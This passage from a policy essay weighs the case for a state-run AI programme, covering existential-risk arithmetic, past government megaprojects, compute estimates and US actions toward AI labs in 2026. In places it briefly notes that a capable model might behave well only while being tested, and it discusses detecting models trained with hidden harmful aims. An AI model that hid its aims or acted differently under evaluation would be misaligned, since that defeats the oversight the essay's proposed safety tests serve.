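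The reviewer's solution comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what we do would lose its point if humanity were about to end. If so, people have a reason of their own to protect the next several generations, but not to sacrifice everything for people living millions of years from now. Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much to spend. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could restart civilisation.

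The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the longtermist calculation in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that the more dangerous the future is, the less there is to gain from saving humanity now. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century and that all centuries are equally valuable. Surviving this century is then worth five centuries on average, counting this one. A programme that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk were only 2 per cent per century, survival would be worth 50 centuries, but the same one-tenth cut would add only 0.2 points, so it would also be worth a tenth of a century. Each percentage point of risk reduction is therefore worth ten times as much in the safer world.

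Longtermists can escape this result if humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives. Suppose the 20 per cent risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 160 centuries. This value depends heavily on how soon the danger passes. If the high risk lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth three centuries, and if it lasts for 50, the cut is worth a tenth of a century again.

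Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes that the danger probably won't pass in this way. Technology created most of today's risk and will keep advancing. Settling other planets, which some people hope would make humanity safe, would mainly protect it against natural disasters, and Ord puts the existential risk from those at only one in 10,000 this century.

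Showing that a time of perils is unlikely may not be enough for Thorstad's purpose. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that even a 1 per cent chance of one makes the expected stakes high. One per cent of 160 centuries is 1.6 centuries, which is still 16 times the value in Thorstad's original model. Thorstad answered in a blog post of December 2025, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that the hypothesis requires the risk to be high today, fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to give this combination of strong claims even a 1 per cent chance. On the other side, *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Chappell is right about how expected value works, so the remaining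 dispute is about the probability, and neither side has much evidence about that.

The outcome of this debate hardly affects the conclusion about how much to spend. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, count only benefits to people alive today, so their results hold whatever happens in later centuries. Even in Thorstad's original model, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth a tenth as much as a century of all human life, which would justify spending many times what the Manhattan Project cost. He accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable and denies only that its value is astronomical.

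### Tiny chances of vast losses

Chappell's 1 per cent raises the question of how small a probability can be before people should ignore it. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if, under that rule, even a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweighs any guaranteed benefit. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

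Some longtermists accept this kind of reasoning. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that there is some chance of creating infinite value in the far future, and that on a fanatical view this chance outweighs everything else. If that were a good argument for a state AI programme, it would be an equally good argument against one, because one can imagine the programme either saving trillions of future people or putting them under a permanent dictatorship. Thorstad illustrates the general point with a joke about a future dictator named Carol who tortures everyone. People can invent such stories forever, so they have to argue about which ones are likely. Chappell agrees that opposite possibilities can cancel out, but thinks the time of perils hypothesis is far more credible than the Carol story.

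One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that the case for reducing AI risk could still hold under such a rule. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks. Thorstad accepts this reply if only the effect of the spending is uncertain. But if the argument also depends on a time of perils, a vast future population and a disputed moral theory, the combined probability could fall below almost any threshold.

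Leaving out the far future avoids the problem more simply, because it limits the loss. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, so a programme that lowers the risk by one in a billion is worth only $3.4 million to the country. The two main studies also use much larger probabilities. Jones's baseline risk is 1 per cent, and Shulman and Thornley need a reduction of one in a thousand.

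### Whether the money would work

A $400 billion programme breaks even, before discounting, if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.012 percentage points, or roughly one in 8,500. That is a small reduction, but spending the money does not guarantee it.

Some safety research creates new dangers. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid defence. Full protection would require a way to push large asteroids off course, but the same technology could push one towards the Earth, so Ord and others think developing it would be a mistake. Hammond conceded that his Manhattan Project for AI safety carries a similar risk.

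Later spending also tends to achieve less than earlier spending. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented figures for engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious outbreak this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. A government that has had good results from its first few billion dollars therefore can't assume that a budget a hundred times larger would buy a hundred times as much safety.

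Neither problem shows that the first few billion would be wasted. Shulman and Thornley think cheap and promising measures are still available because governments have spent so little. This is a stronger argument for rapidly increasing spending from a low level than for spending the trillions in Jones's baseline.

### Safety, speed and control

The studies value reductions in the risk of death, so building a dangerous technology sooner counts as a benefit only if it makes people safer. By the same arithmetic, a programme that raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points does $3.4 trillion of harm to Americans, on top of its cost. An advocate who quotes Jones's figures in support of a crash programme to build AGI is therefore misusing them, because Jones takes the development of AI as given and all the spending in his model goes towards making it less dangerous.

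In an earlier paper, Jones studied the separate question of whether faster progress is worth the danger. He asked what chance of killing everyone people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his finding that explosive growth is worth the risk only if people keep gaining a lot from extra income even when they are already very rich, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. The second condition could hold, since AI might cure many diseases, but that benefit would be a separate argument from the stakes argument, which is about AI's dangers.

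The best argument that speed can improve safety comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. As Jones describes it, humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for adequate protection, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. Thorstad criticised an earlier version of their model for treating consumption as the source of the danger, arguing that the main risks come from advances in technologies such as AI and biotechnology. If he is right, speeding up AI brings the danger sooner without necessarily bringing protection sooner.

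The calculations support public funding. Jones argues that AI labs create huge negative externalities, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Shulman and Thornley add that anyone who works to make the world safer bears much of the burden but gets only a small share of the benefit. They also describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding if several countries share the cost.

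Health agencies, diplomats, military commanders and university researchers would each carry out part of Shulman and Thornley's package, and the calculations behind it do not require one person to direct all the work. The conclusion about control depends on a comparison between a single authority and the alternatives, which neither study makes.

The method would also be a poor guide to that choice because it counts only deaths. A permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would count as no loss. Suppose a single authority lowered every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points. Under this method, that would count as a gain of $3.4 trillion.

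## What large state programmes have achieved and what they need to succeed

Jones had to guess how much safety government spending could buy, and earlier state programmes offer some evidence. People who accept premise 3 usually cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but these don't show that a state can make a technology less dangerous, because neither programme had that aim. The American Covid-19 vaccine programme, which largely worked, and President Reagan's missile shield, which didn't, are closer to the premise because both were meant to protect people.

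### The bomb and the Moon

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in August 1939 had little effect at first. Roosevelt set up a committee, which gave physicists $6,000 for materials. The government became serious only in 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to Stine's study for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The first successful test came in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

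The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project, but companies and universities did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, and the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Nobody knew which method would produce enough fuel for a bomb, so General Groves paid for several at once, including three ways of enriching uranium. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. It cost $2.2 billion, almost 15 times the first estimate of $148 million. According to Groves, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department a blank cheque while they "remained completely in the dark".

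Apollo was public from the start. In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade ended. The landing came a little over eight years later. NASA directed the work and hired contractors to do most of it, and about 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak in the mid-1960s. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion. But the American economy had grown so much between the two that, by Stine's calculation, each took 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year.

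### Vaccines and missile defence

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. It backed six candidate vaccines based on three technologies. It also paid companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, so the government would bear the loss if a vaccine failed. It ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, on condition that regulators authorised the vaccine. They did so in December, seven months after the launch, and authorised Moderna's a week later. Manufacturers had released fewer than 70 million doses by the end of January, far short of the target.

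It is hard to know how much of this success to credit to the programme. Pfizer turned down government money for development, and its German partner BioNTech had begun work months before Warp Speed. Scientists had also spent years studying related coronaviruses. The programme probably did more to speed up manufacturing than discovery. Even so, Warp Speed is better evidence for premise 3 than the bomb or Apollo, because it made people safer. But the companies remained independent, so the programme doesn't support the control conclusion.

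In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative funded research on lasers, particle beams and space-based interceptors that might stop a Soviet missile attack. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists needed at least another decade of research to find out whether the beam weapons could work. The Pentagon lowered its aim from protecting the whole population to disrupting a Soviet first strike, and after the Cold War to stopping a small attack. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993. It had not produced the missile shield Reagan promised, though some supporters believe it pushed the Soviet Union towards arms control.

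| Programme | Approval to goal | Cost at the time | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 2.5 years | $2.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 8 years | $19.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Warp Speed | 7 months to first vaccine | About $18 billion | Under 0.1% |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Never reached | About $30 billion | Under 0.1% |

Advocates of new programmes tend to compare them with the Manhattan Project and Apollo because those two succeeded. Few call for a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to back energy projects that companies considered too risky. It closed six years later, after oil prices fell. The corporation was part of a much longer federal effort on energy research, which Stine estimates cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008. That is more than Apollo cost, but people generally consider the effort less successful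 than Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

### Why some programmes succeed

High stakes don't explain the difference. President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge, apart from preventing war, that the country would face "during our lifetimes", and Reagan's missile shield was meant to prevent more deaths than any vaccine could. Fear of a great loss can lead a government to start and fund a programme, but it doesn't make the problem easier to solve.

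Stine points instead to differences in goals and customers. Anyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or the astronauts had come home. Energy research had several aims, including diverse sources of supply, commercial success and a cleaner environment, which sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the lunar lander, so neither had to compete on price, whereas a new fuel has to be cheap enough for millions of people to buy.

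Success also depends on how developed the underlying science is. Fabius Maximus' *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (2010), a blog post, describes the bomb and Apollo as engineering projects whose science was already well developed. That description fits Apollo better than the bomb, since nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction when Roosevelt gave his first approval. But physicists did know how a bomb could work in principle, while researchers on Reagan's programme didn't know whether their lasers could ever destroy a missile in flight.

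A large budget helps most when a lack of money is holding the work back. Kennedy's engineers had a good idea of what they needed to build and couldn't have paid for it without Congress. More money for missile defence would have bought more experiments but couldn't have guaranteed a discovery.

Advanced AI meets these conditions only in part. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the US-China commission's definition was far more demanding than the usual one, so a government could declare success early or keep changing the goal. The science of making models more capable is better established. Companies have repeatedly improved them by using more computing power and better training methods, so in this respect a programme to build AGI would resemble Apollo more than Reagan's missile shield.

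AI does not meet the condition of having a single customer. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology with uses in countless fields, and they call the idea of a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. A government could still be the only customer for a particular military system, but that would be a smaller project than the one the commission recommended.

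### How large an American AI project could be

The remaining condition is money. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimate what a national project could buy. They assume that the government starts the project, pools private computing resources, and spends about as large a share of GDP as the bomb or the space programme took at its peak. They conclude that the project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest training run up to July 2025.

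They reach this figure in two ways. The first starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. After setting aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assuming that chips improve by 30 per cent a year, they find that the project could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. The second starts from the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. If sales kept growing on trend and the project gathered the chips in the United States, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip of the time, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days.

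The first method assumes a generous budget of 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share that all of NASA received at its peak. Stine's figure for Apollo alone is 0.4 per cent, or about $122 billion a year at 2025 GDP. With that smaller budget, the first method gives about 6 × 10²⁸ calculations, still nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's total.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho still expect the project to get enough power, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They acknowledge that their estimate leaves out other obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, a huge government order could raise prices, and researchers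 need time for smaller trial runs before they risk a very large one.

Private spending has since passed the project's budget. In early 2025, the investors in Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares this with the whole Manhattan Project, which cost less than a third of the lower figure after inflation. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. The plans for 2026 that Fortune listed in October add up to as much as $740 billion. Not all of this money is for AI or will be spent in the United States, but the total is about three times the yearly budget in Berg and Ho's larger scenario. As a share of the American economy, it is roughly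 six times what the Manhattan Project cost in its peak year.

A public budget on the scale of Apollo would therefore add only modestly to what companies already spend, but the government could get a much larger training run by combining the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. For a programme that wants to build AGI quickly, this makes the scale conclusion and the control conclusion harder to separate, because the fastest way to increase scale is to take control of chips that other people own. It is also a reason for caution about premise 3, because all the extra computing power in this scenario goes towards speed, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts associate with a higher risk of catastrophe.

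### What public money can add

A state can still help companies that have enough capital and customers, and faster permits and new power lines might help them more than another hundred billion dollars. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by a recent politics graduate, reports that large data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a connection to the electricity grid. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives similar examples, including a Meta data centre that will take four to five years to build and chip factory upgrades that take about two years.

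Large programmes also need to protect their work from spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier AI lab, and argues that the stakes are too high to leave the labs as they are. Companies have less reason than the government to pay for protection against foreign spies, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. But government control does not guarantee secrecy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded places in the country.

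A government can also pay for work that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell suggest funding unfashionable approaches to building AI and research on safety and security. The essay in the Hamiltonian Journal adds common standards for testing models and research into how they work. Its precedent is SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American semiconductor companies. In the late 1980s, the companies and the Defense Department each paid half of its yearly budget of $200 million. The companies chose the research, and the consortium could not sell chips. The essay credits SEMATECH with the American industry's recovery from Japanese competition, although how much it contributed is disputed. Its budget was also tiny compared with Apollo's. These examples support public spending on AI, but the work they describe hardly requires a mission-scale programme.

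### The Genesis Mission

US President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up science by using AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the programme as "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the energy secretary to build a shared platform that gives researchers access to government supercomputers, AI models, scientific datasets and robotic laboratories. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

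The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The secretary may make agreements with companies and must set rules for who owns the results and who gets access. The order provides no money of its own, and every part of it depends on what Congress appropriates. It also does not give anyone the power to take over a private lab or decide which models a company may train.

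Congress had already set aside $150 million for AI partnerships between companies and national laboratories (Hill Heat, *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization*, 2025). The Energy Department published 26 AI challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026) and offered $293 million for research in March. In July the administration announced more than $5 billion for the mission from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October the department had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). That month's awards included $159 million for larger second-phase projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission,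 quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

Companies have also contributed to the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the donors of software and computing time. Their involvement partly answers a complaint in the Hamiltonian Journal that the mission has no way to bring in private industry. But it also makes the government dependent on these companies for some of its AI, rather than putting it in a position to direct them.

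Money is now the Genesis Mission's main difficulty. Its director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson (2026) that the work is "limited by funding" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Some scientists fear that the mission will take money from other research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview introduced by Zhang (2026), Gil disputes reports that this is already happening.

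Genesis isn't yet a mission-scale programme. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, its share of GDP would be about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak. Its headline goal, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, would also be very hard to check. For example, the number of scientific papers could double simply because AI makes them easier to write. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank Institute for Progress urges the department to promise measurable outcomes and Congress to insist on concrete goals. Some of the 26 challenges may be easier to judge than the mission as a whole.

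Genesis also leaves out most of what the stakes argument is about. The founding order never mentions AGI, loss of control or alignment, and its security provisions cover secrets, hacking and access to data. In August 2026 the Energy Department asked for advice on building open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Such models may be useful to scientists, but the government can't recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Genesis could also speed up research with dangerous uses, especially in biology. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the order as a chance to update the oversight of such research. Genesis is therefore no evidence that Washington has accepted premise 1, despite the comparison with the bomb.

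### The dispute over the analogy

Some critics object to the comparison. Gibbons likens the heads of AI labs to a president with nuclear weapons, but points out that AI causes harm in a different way. A president who orders a nuclear strike kills people directly, within half an hour, whereas a model that a company releases to the public does harm later, if some of its many users turn it to crime or war. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a crash programme to build more powerful models would probably leave it less.

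In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) finds the analogy between AI and the Manhattan Project too comforting. He argues that people reach for history when they are uncertain and tend to choose stories that end well. They remember the project's brilliant scientists and say less about Hiroshima. He sees the main difference as economic, since the state created the bomb project, while AI grew out of private companies' search and advertising businesses. He writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now fuel technologies that threaten the world. A colleague of his observed that closing today's AI companies might crash the stock market, which closing the Manhattan Project would not have done.

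Tooze's Financial Times column (2026) also questions the comparison of dangers. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and the risk to humanity as a whole came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Tooze adds that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic call for regulation, listeners suspect them of protecting their own businesses.

A supporter of state control can use Tooze's economic point to argue for it. If investors' demand for profit makes AI more dangerous, that supports premise 2, and perhaps the government should take over from the investors. But Tooze's argument does undermine the idea that the state could repeat the methods of 1942. Roosevelt had almost no existing industry to deal with, while a president today would face companies that already own the chips, employ the experts and account for a large part of the stock market.

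Chessen and Martell defend a national AI project but drop the comparison to the Manhattan Project. They think a secret, military programme would increase public distrust and provoke a race with China. They prefer Apollo as a model because it was open, civilian and useful to the wider economy. Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses and fund health care and other public services. It would also support neglected research, improve safety, build a national data system, expand the power supply and pursue diplomacy with China.

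Many of these ideas may be worth funding, but together they look more like the energy research after 1973 than like Apollo. Apollo had a single goal, and everyone could check whether it had been met. Its educational benefits and new technologies were by-products. A programme that treated all of those benefits as goals would have trouble setting priorities. If it taught millions of people to use AI but did nothing to prevent loss of control, its managers could reasonably call it a success even though the danger in premise 1 would be just as great.

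### Whether safety can be a mission

Hammond wanted a mission to make AI safe. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he admitted that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a political cliché that seldom merits the hype. He made an exception for AI because of the danger and the short time available. Those are good reasons to want a solution, but Reagan had equally good reasons to want protection from nuclear missiles.

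Safety is much harder to check than capability. One explosion in the New Mexico desert proved that the first atomic bomb worked, but no single test can prove that an AI system is safe, because the system has to behave well in every situation where people use it, including ones nobody has thought of. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Safety work has to continue as models improve, since a method that controls this year's models may fail on more capable ones.

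Warp Speed shows that a mission can include safety when there is a good test. American regulators announced in June 2020 that they expected a vaccine to be at least 50 per cent effective, and companies then ran trials on tens of thousands of volunteers. The results were informative because the volunteers resembled the people who would later get the vaccine. Tests of today's AI models may be much less informative about a superintelligence. The missile shield is a closer precedent because it also had to work against an opponent who could adapt, and nobody could test the whole system without a nuclear war. The Soviet Union could have responded by adding decoys and warheads.

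A government could set narrower goals instead. It could ask for a data centre that a skilled team of hackers fails to break into for a year. It could have one group of researchers train a model with a hidden harmful aim and see whether other groups can find that aim without being told where to look. It could also require a reliable way to shut down thousands of copies of a model at once, tested in regular drills. Success at any of these could be checked, and the people doing the work wouldn't need to agree on a definition of safe AI.

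Such projects also fit the other conditions better than a race to AGI does. Public money could make a larger difference to work that companies neglect, and the government could be the main customer for tests that protect everyone. The science is the weak point, because nobody knows which approach to controlling a superintelligence would work, or whether any would. Groves dealt with a smaller uncertainty by paying for several methods at once, and Warp Speed did the same with six vaccines. A safety programme could likewise fund competing teams, expecting most to fail. Its managers couldn't promise a safe superintelligence by a certain date the way Kennedy promised a Moon landing.

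## Degrees of state control and the case for the strongest

A government that pays competing teams to work on AI safety does not control what companies build. It needs stronger powers to do that. The table lists eight degrees of control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What the government does | Who decides which models to build |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pays for research or data centres, or guarantees loans | Companies |
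| Purchasing | Buys AI services and sets conditions for its suppliers | Companies, which may want to please a large customer |
| Pre-release testing | Examines a model before the public can use it | Companies |
| Equity stakes | Owns part of a company | Companies, with the government as a shareholder |
| Licensing | Forbids companies to train or release certain models without permission | Companies, subject to a government veto |
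| Compulsion | Orders a company to do particular work | The government, for that work |
| Forced merger | Combines the leading labs into one project | The project's leaders, under government direction |
| Full public ownership | Owns the labs and appoints their managers | The government |

The order is approximate. A government with a few shares and no vote may have less influence than one that is a company's largest customer. The first six degrees leave several companies building models, so none of them amounts to the control conclusion. A forced merger and public ownership of every frontier lab both do. But public ownership doesn't have to end competition. The US government owns two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and has them check each other's work.

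### What Washington did in 2026

By December 2026 the US government had used, threatened or discussed every degree in the table up to compulsion. Funding caused the least trouble. Examples include the Genesis Mission and a suggestion by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the government might guarantee the financing of new data centres. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, reports that critics attacked the idea at once, and that Friar then said she had only meant that government should play its part.

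Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. Using it to obtain Claude without the restrictions would have gone beyond purchasing to compulsion.

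The government then did almost the opposite. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that no American company had received this label before. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work. It is hard to see how the government could have justified both forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes sense only if the military needs it, and banning Claude, which makes sense only if the military is safer without it.

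The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude as a security risk of the kind the law covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands until that court acts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because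 since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Testing began as voluntary. A June executive order told agencies to design a framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

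On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models down for everyone the next day. On 26 June the department let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also cut off cybersecurity workers in allied countries.

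Nobody had used export controls in this way before. Lawfare explains that they had applied to AI almost entirely through restrictions on chips. The department acted by sending a private letter, a method it normally uses to stop sales to particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog finds the law a poor fit, partly because export rules cover the release of existing technology, whereas a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concludes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

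On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It objected to making this the normal procedure, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The United States therefore has something close to licensing in practice, but no published rules on what a company must do to get permission.

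The talks on equity stakes have produced less. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* traces them to 2025, when Sam Altman reportedly first raised the idea. By July 2026 OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values that stake at about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The two sides had set no terms by July and have apparently announced no deal since.

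A stake of this size would give the government little formal control, but it would create a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have money at stake when deciding whether to hold back an OpenAI model. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4 billion on its shares. Moving up the table from testing to part-ownership could therefore make the government a worse regulator.

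### Why companies might mishandle it

Premise 2 is the claim that existing firms, markets and agencies will probably mishandle the technology. For companies, the economic case begins with safety research, which is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose OpenAI spends a billion dollars on a reliable way to detect deceptive models. If it publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, their models stay as dangerous as before. OpenAI pays the whole cost either way and receives only part of the possible benefit, so it will probably spend too little.

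Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. But if only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Each therefore has a reason to release early, even if each would prefer that both waited.

Theft harms outsiders in a similar way. Suppose a company would lose $2 billion if a foreign government stole its best model, and everyone else would lose $20 billion. Better security would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent. The lower risk is worth $8 billion to everyone else but only $0.8 billion to the company, so the company won't pay for it.

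Some evidence suggests that labs behave as in these invented examples. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for their April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew its security was weak but cared more about staying ahead, and that they expected at most a light punishment from the government. The Harrises also found that companies had little commercial reason to study how to control a superintelligence, since most existing techniques serve to keep a model from embarrassing its maker. The people quoted are anonymous, so their accounts are better evidence of a common worry than of how often thefts occur. The Harrises acknowledge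 that most labs had improved their security somewhat in the previous year.

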